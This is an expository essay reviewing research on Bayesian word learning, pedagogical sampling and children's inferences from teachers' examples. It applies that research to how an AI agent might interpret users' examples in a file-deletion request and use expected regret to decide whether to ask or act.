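When a child hears an adult call a dalmatian a "dax", the word could mean dalmatian or dog. If the adult then calls two more dalmatians daxes, "dog" becomes less likely, because if the word meant dog, another breed should have come up. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) proposed that people learn words this way. In its experiments, both adults and children applied a new word more narrowly after three closely matching examples than after one.

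A second study by Xu and Tenenbaum, *Sensitivity to sampling in Bayesian word learning* (2007), varied who chose the examples. Preschoolers limited a new word to the objects most similar to the examples when a teacher who knew the word had picked the examples, but not when the children had picked them. The theory predicts this difference. If a child picks three dalmatians and hears that all three are daxes, she learns nothing from the absence of poodles, because she left them out herself.

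Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) offered a simpler explanation for the effect of seeing three examples. Xu and Tenenbaum had shown the examples together. People compare objects they see side by side, which draws their attention to shared details and makes those details easier to remember. They might then apply the word narrowly without considering how someone chose the examples. When Spencer and colleagues showed the objects one at a time, for a second each, the effect disappeared and even tended to reverse, with people generalizing more broadly from three examples than from one.

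Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments to settle the matter, each with 50 participants recruited online. Participants saw one or three pictures with a made-up name, such as three green peppers called "wugs", and then picked out all the other wugs from 24 pictures. The earlier studies had differed in whether the pictures appeared together, but also in the order of the trials, whether trials of one type came in a block, and whether the same category kept its name. Lewis and Frank varied all four features.

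They reproduced both of the earlier results and found that the order of the trials explained the difference. When the single-example trials came first, people generalized much more narrowly from three examples than from one, with effect sizes (differences measured in standard deviations) between 1.10 and 1.43. Showing the pictures together or one by one made no reliable difference. When the three-example trials came first, the effect sizes fell to between −0.43 and 0.02, because people generalized narrowly from single examples too.

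Lewis and Frank suggest that these participants still had the three earlier pictures in mind, so the single picture no longer seemed like the only example. This is plausible when the name stays the same, but the effect also vanished in experiments that gave the single picture a new name, where the earlier pictures were not examples of the word. Perhaps those participants had concluded that the task was about narrow categories. In either case, the experiments count strongly against the idea that the effect depends on seeing the objects together. They do not show that people calculate likelihoods, and because the effect can disappear when the trial order changes, it is an unreliable guide to what someone will infer from any one set of examples.

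Xu and Tenenbaum's second study, which compares examples picked by teachers with examples picked by learners, is better evidence for reasoning about choice, because comparing and remembering objects doesn't obviously explain why it matters who picked them.

### Squeaky balls

Before they can say much, infants seem to consider how examples were chosen. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested children of about 15 months with a box that had a transparent front. An experimenter took three blue balls from the box, one at a time, and squeezed each to make it squeak. She then handed the child a yellow ball, which did not squeak, and the researchers watched whether the child squeezed it.

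Fifteen of the children saw a box with 12 blue balls and 4 yellow ones, and the other 15 saw a box with 4 blue and 12 yellow. The experimenter did exactly the same thing in both cases. When the box was mostly blue, 80% of the infants squeezed the yellow ball, compared with 33% when it was mostly yellow. Drawing three blue balls in a row is unremarkable when most of the balls are blue, but when most are yellow, it suggests that the experimenter was picking blue ones for a reason, perhaps because only those squeak.

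Gweon and colleagues put this reasoning into a formula. Let β be the share of blue balls in the box and n the number that the experimenter takes out. If she draws at random, the chance of getting only blue balls is βⁿ, whichever balls squeak. If she picks only squeaky balls and all balls squeak, the chance is again βⁿ. But if she picks only squeaky balls and only the blue ones squeak, she is certain to draw blue. Writing s for the infant's prior probability that she is picking squeaky balls, the evidence that all balls squeak, compared with only the blue ones, is:

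L = βⁿ / (s + (1 − s)βⁿ)

A value of 1 means the draws favor neither possibility, and a value near zero means they favor "only the blue ones". Gweon and colleagues set s to one half, so the infant has to work out from the draws both how the experimenter is choosing and which balls squeak.

The first result has a duller explanation. Infants might be happy to extend a property from the more common kind of ball to the rarer kind, but not the other way around. Gweon (2012), in *Learning in the Social Context*, her doctoral thesis, describes the follow-up experiments that tested such alternatives:

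| What happened | Most balls in the box | L | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter took 3 blue balls | Blue | 0.59 | 80% |
| Experimenter took 1 blue ball | Yellow | 0.40 | 82% |
| Experimenter took 2 blue balls | Yellow | 0.12 | 47% |
| Experimenter took 3 blue balls | Yellow | 0.03 | 33%, and 38% in a repeat |
| 3 blue balls fell out of the shaken box | Yellow | 1.00 | 76% |

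One blue ball from a mostly yellow box is not suspicious, and most infants went on to squeeze the yellow ball. The result was the same, 82%, when the experimenter squeezed that single ball six times, so the infants were not just reacting to how much blue squeaking they had seen. The last row is the most telling. Here the experimenter turned the box upside down and shook it, and three blue balls dropped out. The infants saw the same unlikely sample as before, but this time nobody had selected it, and most of them tried the yellow ball. (The experimenter had hidden the three balls in a secret compartment.)

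There were only 15 to 17 infants in each condition, and the close match between the formula and the results rests on very few data points. *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, a commentary, also counts more than 7,560 reasonable Bayesian models that the researchers could have built for the same task, depending on which possibilities they let the infant consider. A good fit by one of them is therefore weak evidence that infants' minds contain that model. This objection matters less for the comparison between the balls the experimenter picked and the balls that fell out, because the infants behaved differently in the two cases whatever the right formula is.

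### What adults do with a teacher's examples

The infant experiments show that infants are sensitive to strong sampling, but they do not test whether learners think about a teacher who is thinking about them. Shafto and colleagues tested this in three experiments, all with adults.

In the first, 73 undergraduates in Louisville played a rectangle game. Those acting as teachers saw a rectangle on a board and marked two points to help someone else guess it, and the computer showed whether each point was inside or outside. Adjusted for area, 87% of inside points were in the corners and 97% of outside points were in the zone nearest the rectangle. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while learners who had picked their own points did not.

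A learner can need far fewer examples when a teacher chooses them helpfully. To be certain of a rectangle from random points, a learner needs six particular ones, two inside and four outside, while someone who trusts the teacher can make a good guess from two. The comparison between the groups is imperfect because the learners who picked their own points also saw different points.

The second experiment avoided this problem. In Berkeley, 28 students looked at 27 cards with lines of various lengths and chose three to teach someone what the lines were like. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long one, whereas random draws would mostly give three medium ones. Another 84 people then saw three cards, either picked by the teachers or drawn at random, and judged whether new lines belonged to the same set. In each group, the researchers told some people that a teacher had picked the cards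 and others that the choice was random. Those told that a teacher had picked them generalized less broadly, whichever kind of cards they saw. Strong sampling can't explain this, since the cards came from inside the concept whether people were told the choice was a teacher's or random.

In the third experiment, 86 Louisville undergraduates reasoned about three events that could cause one another. Suppose a teacher switches on event 1 twice, and events 2 and 3 follow both times. Event 1 might cause both of the others, or it might cause event 2, which then causes event 3 in a chain. But a teacher who wanted to convey the chain would have used the second turn to switch on event 2 and show that only event 3 follows. Since the teacher repeated event 1, it is more likely to be the common cause of the other two. Learners who thought a teacher had chosen the demonstrations leaned toward the common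 cause more than learners who thought someone had just been trying things out.

Practice as a teacher also helped. In the causal experiment, people who had first chosen demonstrations for someone else later showed all four effects the model predicts for learners, while people who had only been learners showed two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that the former teachers remembered which examples they had used for which concept, so they did not have to work it out again. If so, people get some of the benefit of the two equations from memory.

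Some findings suggest that children understand parts of this too. Shafto and colleagues cite an experiment by Rhodes, Gelman and Brickman (2010), in which six-year-olds who had to teach someone a fact about dogs preferred to show a golden retriever, a dalmatian and a collie rather than three dalmatians. The preschoolers who explored a toy less after a full lesson had apparently also inferred something from what the teacher left out.

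Teaching may also affect what children expect to learn. In one hiding game, an adult repeatedly puts a toy under container A and then, in full view, under container B. Ten-month-olds often keep searching under A, but Topál and colleagues (2008) found that they do so much less when the adult does not make eye contact or call them by name. Csibra and Gergely think that these signals make infants expect a general lesson, such as "A is where toys go". In Bayesian terms, teaching would then change the prior, while pedagogical sampling changes the likelihood. The two effects can occur together and can conflict, because expecting a general lesson encourages a child to extend what she has seen, while the size principle favors staying close to the examples.

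People's examples also do not always show the limits of what they mean. Shafto and colleagues discuss a study by Avrahami and colleagues (1997) in which adults teaching categories of shapes that were hard to tell apart mostly chose clear cases, well away from the boundary. The teaching equations also predict this if they allow for a learner who might misperceive a borderline shape. An agent should therefore be cautious, because a user who names two finance reports may simply consider them the most obvious examples of old reports.

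### Language models and suspicious coincidences

An agent that doesn't draw these inferences treats the two finance reports only as two old reports. It may then wrongly delete all 20, which the literal words allow, or ask whether the user meant the finance reports or everything old, as if the examples had given no hint. When researchers told GPT-5.4 to ask about every ambiguity, it asked many questions about things that users had already stated outright. Information that a user conveys only through the choice of examples is probably even easier to overlook.

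*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models apply the size principle. It used the number game, in which a program produces a few numbers between 1 and 100 and the player guesses which others it would produce. After seeing 16, 32 and 2, most people expect powers of two, although even numbers also fit. The range contains 7 powers of two and 50 even numbers, so strong sampling favors the powers of two by about 7 to 1 after one example and 364 to 1 after three.

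The researchers compared five models' answers with those of 606 people from an earlier study. They also made a city game, for which they had no human data. Given Austin, Dallas and Houston, a player should think of Texas before the whole United States. For each set of examples, the researchers checked which rule best matched a model's yes-or-no answers. A model that follows the size principle should match the smallest rule more closely as the examples accumulate.

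Given only the game's instructions, the models mostly did no better than random answers or a program that always says yes. Llama-3-8B said yes to 85% of the numbers, while people said yes to 24%. GPT-4o improved slightly once it had three or four examples. Saying yes to nearly everything is a simple form of overgeneralization, since it amounts to assuming the widest rule.

GPT-4o scored 0.98 out of 1 on separate questions about the properties of single numbers, such as whether 2 is even, so the result came from failing to use these facts rather than from lacking them. When the prompt listed each number's properties (64 is even, a perfect square, a power of two and so on), most of the models began to favor the smallest rule as the number of examples grew. GPT-4o's answers then closely matched people's in the number game. The weaker models were less consistent, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear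 pattern.

GPT-4o also did well with less help. The researchers showed it two worked answers, each giving a verdict and then the rule behind it, and left it to find the relevant properties itself. This suggests that a capable model can apply the size principle once something prompts it to think of the candidates. Current models are far stronger than these five, and many reason at length before answering, which gives them a chance to think of the candidates without help. They may therefore do much better by default.

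Coming up with candidate rules is also harder outside the game. Padmanabhan and colleagues worked with 33 rules for numbers and 18 for cities, and every item clearly either fitted a given rule or did not. An agent with a folder of reports has to think of rules such as "finance", "2023" and "before 2025" itself, and count the reports that fit each one, before it can apply the size principle.

### Learning from people who are showing something

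The same two finance reports can be better or worse evidence, depending on what the user was doing. If the agent only saw the user delete them while working, the user had no reason to make the choice informative. If the user pointed at them and said "such as these", the user was trying to communicate.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave differently in these two situations. In their first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half just had to reach the goal. The others had to show a partner where it was, and earned a bonus if the partner did well. Reaching the goal was enough to reveal it, but those showing a partner still tended to take a route that ruled out the other goals early. They did this in an average of 1.82 out of 3 rounds per goal, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task.

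The second experiment, with another 60 people, used tiles in three colors, and each color could be safe or lose people points. People who were just doing the task took the shortest safe route. People who were demonstrating it made detours across safe colors, and even walked back and forth between them, to show that those tiles were safe. Ho and colleagues had predicted this with the teacher's equation, using routes as the examples and the values of the tiles as the concept.

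They then gave the routes to a standard program for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions. The program treated everyone as simply doing the task, yet it learned the values of the tiles more accurately from the people who were showing. So a system can benefit from good teaching even if it isn't designed to recognize it.

A system may learn more if it knows that the examples were chosen on purpose. In *Pedagogical learning*, an early attempt to build such a system, Ouyang and Frank (2017) had 39 people teach regular expressions, which are patterns that match certain strings of text. One pattern matched any string of exactly five digits. The teachers could give as many matching and non-matching strings as they liked. They often gave a matching string and then a near miss, such as 12345 followed by 1234A. This contrast shows where the pattern stops matching,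 and random strings would rarely provide it.

Ouyang and Frank compared two learning programs on these examples. The first assumed weak sampling. The second ran one round of the recursion, estimating for each candidate pattern how likely a helpful teacher would be to give these particular strings. The second program did at least as well as the first at every setting they tried, and sometimes far better. In one case, it gave the right pattern a probability of 0.8, compared with the first program's 0.25.

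The programs had an easy task because they chose from only three candidate patterns each time. Ouyang and Frank also kept the calculation manageable by considering only sets of examples that people had given. With more candidates, the calculation soon takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to simulate the teacher, who has to simulate a learner for every set of examples. The program also depends on the teacher being careful. People labeled 6.6% of their strings wrongly, and Ouyang and Frank suspect that such errors do more damage to a learner that expects every example to be helpful.

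## When the examples were not chosen with care

A user who types "Delete the old reports, such as these two" may have copied the first two names in the window without thinking. If so, the agent has no reason to treat the finance reports as a hint. Children face the same problem with adults, who forget things, get interrupted and sometimes know little about the toy they are demonstrating. By age four or five, children allow for some of this.

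### What a lesson can cost

In the toy experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues, the adult who gave the full lesson knew about all four functions but showed only the squeaker. She then encouraged the child to play and figure out how the toy worked, as she did in the other three groups. The researchers counted how many kinds of action each child tried, so repeated pulls on the same tube counted once.

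| What the child saw | Kinds of action | Share of playtime on the squeaker | Other functions found | Playtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lesson | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 | 119 s |
| Lesson broken off after the squeak | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 | 180 s |
| Squeak set off as if by accident | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 | 133 s |
| No demonstration | 6.15 | – | 1.15 | 206 s |

The children who had the full lesson tried fewer kinds of action even in the first minute, 3.16 compared with 3.75 to 4.90 in the other groups. They also stopped playing sooner, but that alone probably doesn't explain why they tried less.

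The interrupted lesson is the most useful comparison. The adult began as in the full lesson, but after the squeak she said she had forgotten to write something down and left. When these children explored, they behaved more like those who had seen no demonstration.

The children lost out by exploring less because the experimenter deliberately held back three functions, and they had no way of knowing that. If a teacher had shown them everything she knew, they would have missed little.

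### When silence is evidence

In *Learning from others*, Shafto, Goodman and Frank illustrate this reasoning with a man called Tim and a simplified toy. The toy has zero, one or two functions, with each number equally likely at first. Tim makes it squeak and stops, so it has at least one. If he made it squeak by accident, the probability is 0.5 that it has one function and 0.5 that it has two. The probabilities are the same if Tim just loves squeaking, because he would then have no reason to show a second function.

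If Tim is teaching, the numbers change. If the toy has one function, he can show it or show nothing. A learner who thinks he acts at random would give the truth, that the toy has one function, a probability of 1/2 after the squeak and 1/3 after nothing. A teacher who chooses in proportion to these probabilities shows the squeak 60% of the time. If the toy has two functions, showing both would leave the learner certain, so he shows the squeak alone just 27% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a learner who knows this and sees only the squeak should give a probability of 0.69 that it is the toy's only function. Further rounds of reasoning push this toward certainty.

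The 27% figure holds only if Tim knows about the second function, wants the learner to find out about it, and is free to continue. Otherwise, he may well stop after one squeak even if the toy does something else, so his stopping is no longer evidence that it doesn't. In the experiment, the accidental squeak suggested that the adult didn't know the toy, and the interruption meant that she wasn't free to continue.

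### Lessons meant for someone else

A teacher chooses examples to suit a particular learner, so an overheard lesson is informative only if it would have suited the listener too. In a second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, Bonawitz and colleagues tested whether children understand this. The adult gave the squeaker lesson to the child, to another child about two meters away, or to the child's parent at the same distance. In a fourth group, she gave no lesson and said to herself that she liked to make her toy squeak.

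Children who had the lesson themselves tried 3.13 kinds of action, and those who overheard another child's lesson tried 3.94. Those who overheard their parent's lesson tried 5.31, about the same as the 5.13 of children who heard the adult talking to herself. The children seem to have assumed that another child knew about as little as they did, but that a lesson for an adult might leave out things adults already know. They were equally likely to learn about the squeaker from either overheard lesson, which makes it less plausible that they paid less attention to a familiar parent than to an unfamiliar child.

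These results bear on natural pedagogy, Csibra and Gergely's theory that eye contact and the sound of their own name lead children to expect a general lesson. In this theory, such signals engage a special way of learning. In the sampling account, they are evidence that a teacher is choosing examples for the child, but the child should ignore them if it turns out the teacher isn't doing this.

In the broken-off lesson, children got these signals and explored widely anyway. In the overheard lesson, the adult directed the signals at another child, and the children who overheard still explored less. Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that signals aimed at the child are neither sufficient nor necessary to reduce exploration. This counts against a simple version of natural pedagogy in which the signals automatically lead children to infer that there is nothing more to find. It doesn't refute the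 theory, which is mainly about infants. Preschoolers may have learned since infancy that teaching can happen without eye contact, and those who overheard the lesson could see the adult using the signals with the other child.

In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, where teaching narrowed play only after a demonstration, some of the 148 children discovered a function by themselves before the adult told them, "This is how this toy can be played with!" They spent 53% of their playtime on that function, about as much as children who had received a demonstration (52%), but they tried 5.75 kinds of action, compared with 4.44. So the adult's comment seems to have told children what mattered without suggesting that there was nothing else. (The differences in how many other functions the children found pointed the same way but were not statistically significant in the main analysis.)

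Similarly, the agent can infer from the words "such as these two" that the two reports matter, but not how carefully the user picked them.

### Teachers who leave things out

Some teachers give incomplete lessons without a good reason. In 2014, Hyowon Gweon and three colleagues had six- and seven-year-olds watch a puppet teach someone about a toy by showing one function. Children rated the puppet lower if they knew the toy had three more functions. When the same puppet later showed these children one function of a new toy, they explored it more broadly than children whose puppet had left nothing out.

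Younger children find it harder to judge a teacher who leaves something out. *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018) reports a study in which children rated two teachers, one who showed the only function of a toy and one who showed just one of a toy's four functions. Six- and seven-year-olds gave the teacher who left functions out a lower rating, regardless of which teacher they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had seen the complete lesson first. Gweon and Asaba suggest that young children have trouble thinking, without a prompt, of what the teacher could have shown instead. Five-year-olds have a similar difficulty with the sentence "the boy ate some cookies" when he ate them all, and they do better after hearing relevant uses of "all".

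The children in the squeaker experiments were also mostly four or five. So children that age draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out, but they can't yet reliably tell when she has left out too much.

Children who have first seen an example of good teaching can even take into account what a teacher knew. In *Didn't know, or didn't show?*, Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon (2017) told preschoolers that some people were in teaching school and needed ratings from 0 to 20. The children first saw an excellent teacher, who showed all four functions of a toy. They then watched videos in which other teachers explored the toy until a learner walked in and asked how it worked. One teacher had discovered only one function, a beep, and showed it. Another had discovered all four but also showed only the beep.

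The learner got the same lesson in both cases, but the children gave the first teacher 11.5 on average and the second 7.8. A teacher who knew everything and showed two dull functions got 11.9, so children also noticed how much someone left out. The study was small, with 24 children in the final sample after the researchers excluded seven who placed the teachers on the scale in the order they appeared.

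Even when a teacher can be excused for leaving something out, a learner can't safely assume she showed everything. The teacher who knew only about the beep did her best, but a learner who concluded that the toy only beeps would be wrong.

In all these studies, the children already knew what the toy could do, so they could see what the teacher had left out. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026) examines what children do when they can't check. One character told them that "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is true but useless, and another that "a dibleur is a bird", which could be false. Of 114 children aged four to eleven, 98 chose the second character as better at explaining things. In a further study, children judged that someone who said more about dibleurs knew more about them. They rejected the more informative speaker when her claims were obviously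 wrong, such as "a bird is a shoe".

How much someone says is therefore a clue to how much they know, which partly determines what we can infer from their silence. But a confident speaker can say a lot and still be mistaken.

### Copying more than necessary

Teachers can also include things the learner doesn't need. In *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011), an adult performed five sequences of three actions on a toy, such as squishing, pulling and shaking it. The three sequences that made the toy play music began differently but ended with the same two actions. The two that failed did not contain that pair, so the first action was probably unnecessary.

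The adult told 27 children, aged about four and a half, that she didn't know how to make the toy go. Ten of them copied a full successful sequence of three actions, and seven performed only the last two. She told another 27 that she would show them how the toy worked. Fourteen of them copied all three actions, and none performed only the last two. The remaining children in both groups did something else. If two actions were enough, a teacher who knew the toy would presumably have shown just those two. Children who trust her may therefore copy an unnecessary step, while those watching an adult who doesn't know the toy rely more on the pattern of successes and failures.

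Shafto, Goodman and Frank calculate a similar effect for a box with two buttons. Bob presses both and a light comes on. If he pressed them at random, the probability that both are necessary is 1/3. If he knows how the box works and wants the light on, the probability rises to 1/2, because he could have pressed just one if one were enough. If he is teaching, the probability is 0.67 after one round of reasoning. Unlike with Tim's squeak, a learner gains something from knowing what Bob wanted, even if Bob wasn't teaching.

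A teacher's wording can make children copy less rigidly. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, a review of how humans teach, notes that children copy inefficient actions more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after hearing "this is how she always does it".

### Two ways to be wrong about a teacher

An AI system that learns from people's behavior can learn too little by mistaking a demonstration for ordinary behavior, or too much by mistaking ordinary behavior for a demonstration. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse.

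One of their examples is a robot that knows it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. It sees a person walk on the pavement. Someone who is just going somewhere would be equally likely to use either surface if grass were allowed, so with equal priors, the robot should put the probability that grass is forbidden at 2/3. But someone who wanted to show that grass was allowed would always walk on it. A robot that expects a demonstration therefore concludes that grass is certainly forbidden, even if the person was just going somewhere.

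Milli and Dragan call people "literal" if they simply pursue their goal and "pedagogic" if they also try to teach it. A literal robot assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that they are teaching. If the person and the robot share the same payoff, U, the four possible pairs always have this ranking:

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

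The proof takes three steps, one for each inequality. First, the pedagogic robot is, by definition, the best partner for a pedagogic person. Second, a pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, so does at least as well with it as a literal person would. Third, the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. A robot that wrongly expects the person to teach therefore gives the worst result of the four pairings, or ties for worst.

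This ranking doesn't settle which robot to build, because it compares results with different people, and a designer can choose only the robot. Suppose the payoffs are 10, 7, 6 and 5, in the order above. With a pedagogic person, the literal robot scores 3 points less than the pedagogic robot, but with a literal person it scores only 1 point more. These payoffs fit the ranking, yet wrongly choosing the literal robot loses more points than wrongly choosing the pedagogic one.

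The data from real people are more useful here. Milli and Dragan used the routes that 60 people took across colored tiles in an experiment by Ho and colleagues. Some people were just doing the task, and others were demonstrating it. Each robot had to work out which of eight possible combinations of safe and unsafe colors was the right one. The literal robot did better with people who were just doing the task. More surprisingly, it also did at least as well with people who were trying to teach, though any advantage there could be due to chance.

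The pedagogic robot did better with simulated people who followed its model of teaching exactly, so the problem was how real people taught. Only 70.0% of those asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points, to 90%. At that accuracy it would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

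It didn't help to give the pedagogic robot a more realistic model of people that mixed the two kinds of behavior. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want. Its predictions may improve mostly for actions that reveal the goal anyway, and get worse for ambiguous ones.

This evidence comes from a single task. Ouyang and Frank's program for learning text patterns benefited from assuming that its teacher was helpful, but they compared it with a program that assumed weak sampling and so learned nothing from how people chose their examples, whereas Milli and Dragan's literal robot already learns from the fact that people act with a purpose. The two studies suggest that a system should assume that people have reasons for what they do, but be more careful about assuming that they chose their actions to inform it.

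### What an agent could check

In the deletion example, even interpreting the examples literally can go wrong. This corresponds to strong sampling, which gives the finance reading a probability of 0.83. But if the user just copied the first two names on the screen, and both happened to be finance reports from 2023, the user would have named the same two under any of the three readings. The probability of the finance reading should then stay at 0.33.

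For this instruction, too much confidence in the finance reading only leaves some unwanted files behind. If the user instead writes, "Keep reports like these two and delete everything else," the same overconfidence is much worse, because the agent might delete up to 16 reports the user wanted to keep. An agent that is wrongly 83% sure will also see less need to ask first.

The agent can consider more than one assumption about how the user chose the examples. Suppose it starts with a 90% probability that the user picks at random from the reports that should go, and a 10% probability that the user copies the top two names on the list. If the examples are the top two names, a user who copies was certain to give them, while a user who picks at random had at most a 1 in 16 chance of doing so. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of copying from 10% to 82%, and the probability of the finance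 reading is only 0.43. If the examples come from further down the list, the user can't have copied the top two, and the probability of the finance reading returns to 0.83.

An agent with access to the folder, and to some record of what the user was doing, could check several other things:

- Whether the user knows the files. Someone who wrote the reports can pick telling examples. Someone who took over the folder yesterday may not know that it contains any sales reports.
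- What else the user could see. After a search for "finance", every report on the screen is a finance report, so naming two of them is no hint.
- How the names got into the message. Typing them one by one suggests a choice, while pasting a block of names in the folder's order suggests very little. A long pasted list can also make a user look more knowledgeable than they are.
- Whether the user finished. A message that ends in "such as these two and" is like the lesson that broke off after the squeak.
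- Who the message was for. If the user forwards an instruction written for a colleague, it may leave out whatever that colleague already knew.

The agent can also learn from experience with a particular user. If someone once named two examples and later complained that most of the files were still there, the agent should read less into that person's next two examples. The six-year-olds adjusted in a similar way by exploring the new toy more broadly. But they had seen what the puppet left out, whereas an agent usually finds out only if the user complains.

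## Deciding whether to ask or to act

An agent that is 83% sure the user meant only the four finance reports has to decide whether that is sure enough to act. The answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble a question would cause. An agent that asks whenever it has the slightest doubt will pester its user, but if it asks only when it has no idea what the user meant, it will sometimes delete the wrong files.

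### Expected regret

One way to weigh these costs is to calculate expected regret, which is how much an agent stands to lose, on average, by acting now instead of with full information. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, use it to model when people ask clarifying questions. The regret of an action a, if h is the right reading, is the difference between the best payoff available under h and the payoff of a:

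Regret(h, a) = U(h, best action for h) − U(h, a)

The agent doesn't know which reading is right, so it averages over them:

Expected regret(a) = Σ P(h) × Regret(h, a)

The agent then identifies the action with the lowest expected regret. It should ask if that regret is greater than the loss from asking. Decision theorists also call this lowest expected regret the expected value of perfect information, because it is what the agent would gain on average by learning the right reading before it acts.

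Suppose the penalty for leaving behind reports that should be deleted is 1, however many there are, because the user can fix it with one more sentence. The penalty for deleting reports that should stay is 20, and the penalty for asking is 0.5. An agent that deletes only the four finance reports incurs no penalty if the user meant those, and a penalty of 1 if the user meant either of the wider readings. With the posterior from strong sampling (0.83, 0.13 and 0.03), its expected regret is 0.17, which is less than the penalty for asking, so it should delete the four reports without asking.

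| Situation | Delete 4 | Delete 10 | Delete 20 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior 0.83, 0.13, 0.03 | 0.17 | 16.7 | 19.3 | Delete 4 |
| All three readings equally likely | 0.67 | 7.0 | 13.3 | Ask |
| Posterior 0.83, 0.13, 0.03, but leaving reports costs 10 | 1.67 | 17.0 | 19.3 | Ask |

The last row could describe a folder that a client can open tonight. The agent is as sure of the finance reading as in the first row, but an incomplete job is now ten times as bad. The agent would have to be at least 95% sure of that reading to delete just the four reports without asking.

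The wording of the instruction can have the same effect. If the user says "Keep reports like these two and delete everything else" and the original costs apply, the safest option becomes keeping all 20 old reports. But the user probably wanted to keep only four, so this option is probably wrong, and its expected regret is 0.97. The agent should ask, although its probabilities haven't changed.

Whether to ask also depends on the probabilities. If the user may just have copied the top two names on the list, the probability of the finance reading falls to 0.43 and the regret of the cautious deletion rises to 0.57, just enough to justify a question.

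The calculation is reliable only if its costs are accurate, and nobody gives an agent a list of costs. The result also depends on how the agent counts them. If every leftover report cost 1 separately, the cautious deletion in the first row would have an expected regret of 1.33, and the agent should ask. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that there is no obvious common scale for comparing a few wasted seconds with something irreversible.

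The rule also assumes that the answer will show which reading is correct. If all three readings are equally likely, asking "Which ones do you mean?" is worth up to 0.67. Asking "Only the finance ones?" is worth 0.33, which is too little to justify asking, because a "no" still leaves two possible readings. So an agent has to work out its question before it can fully decide whether to ask.

### Drinks and cabinets

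Tsvilodub and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people weigh uncertainty against cost in this way. In the first, 125 people recruited online read short scenes, such as one where a customer walks into a bar and asks, "What drinks do you have?" The bar had two kinds of drink, with either two or four of each, and the scene said either that customers were equally likely to want each kind or that they almost certainly wanted a particular one. Participants chose one of four replies: list every drink, list only one kind, list only the other kind, or ask what the customer wanted.

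When the menu was long, people asked more often if they didn't know what the customer would like. When it was short, not knowing made no reliable difference to how often they asked, but they listed everything more often.

Expected regret explains the pattern fairly well. In the researchers' model, a list of the right kind of drink is worth 1, a list of the wrong kind is worth 0, and a full list is worth 1 minus the effort of giving it. Fitting the model to people's choices put that effort at 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one. If the customer's taste is unknown, the best reply is the full list, and its regret equals the effort. Regret is therefore 0.32 for the long menu with an unknown taste, and between 0.11 and 0.17 in the other three situations.

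The model has no sharp cutoff between acting and asking. With the fitted values, the chance of asking is 50% at a regret of 0.18 and about 62% at 0.32. Versions of the model that ignored either the uncertainty or the effort fitted the data worse. (Even the full model missed something: people who had no idea what the customer wanted tended to list the kind of drink that the scene had mentioned last.)

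In the second experiment, 120 participants, two of whom the researchers excluded, read scenes involving instructions. In one, a friend says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. People rated how likely they would be to open each cabinet, ask which one, or do something else. In some scenes a mistake would be trivial, and in others it would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

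Adding a second possible action raised the ratings for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but adding a third did not raise them further. Willingness to act fell by about 26 points with the second action and by another 8 with the third. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether they know enough to act and only then compare the possible actions. That may be right, but the second drop has a simpler explanation, because any single cabinet is less likely to be chosen when there are three instead of two.

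People were also more inclined to ask when a mistake would be more serious, but only by about 4 points. Even when the worst outcome was opening the wrong cabinet, adding a second option raised the ratings for asking by about 19 points. The rule recommends less asking than that, since looking in both cabinets is hardly any trouble. Perhaps people overstate how much they would ask, because asking in an imagined kitchen takes no effort. The human builders in the Minecraft-like game, who could easily undo a wrong guess, rarely asked which block the architect meant.

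Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't vary the drawbacks of asking, such as the delay or the risk of looking incompetent in front of a boss. Their experiments are also evidence only about adults.

### Infants and preschoolers who ask for help

Children ask for help selectively long before they can discuss what they know. In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) tested 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and after 3 to 12 seconds the infant pointed to a box to get the toy back. On some trials a curtain hid the boxes while the experimenter placed the toy, so the infant could not know where it was. Half the infants had learned in training that they could turn to their parent for help. The parents of the other half did not respond.

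When they pointed to a box, infants who could get help chose the correct one 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. Both groups answered correctly on about the same share of all trials, but the infants with access to help made fewer mistakes. This suggests that they asked for help when they would otherwise have chosen the wrong box. If they had just been more motivated, they should have given more correct answers. They also asked more often when the curtain had hidden the toy's location and when they had to remember the location for longer.

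Fourteen of the 40 infants who could ask for help never did, and they were right only 56% of the time. Those who asked were right 72% of the time when they pointed. In the group whose parents did not respond, some infants also looked at their parent, but no more often on hard trials than on easy ones. So infants apparently have to learn that help is available before they use it strategically.

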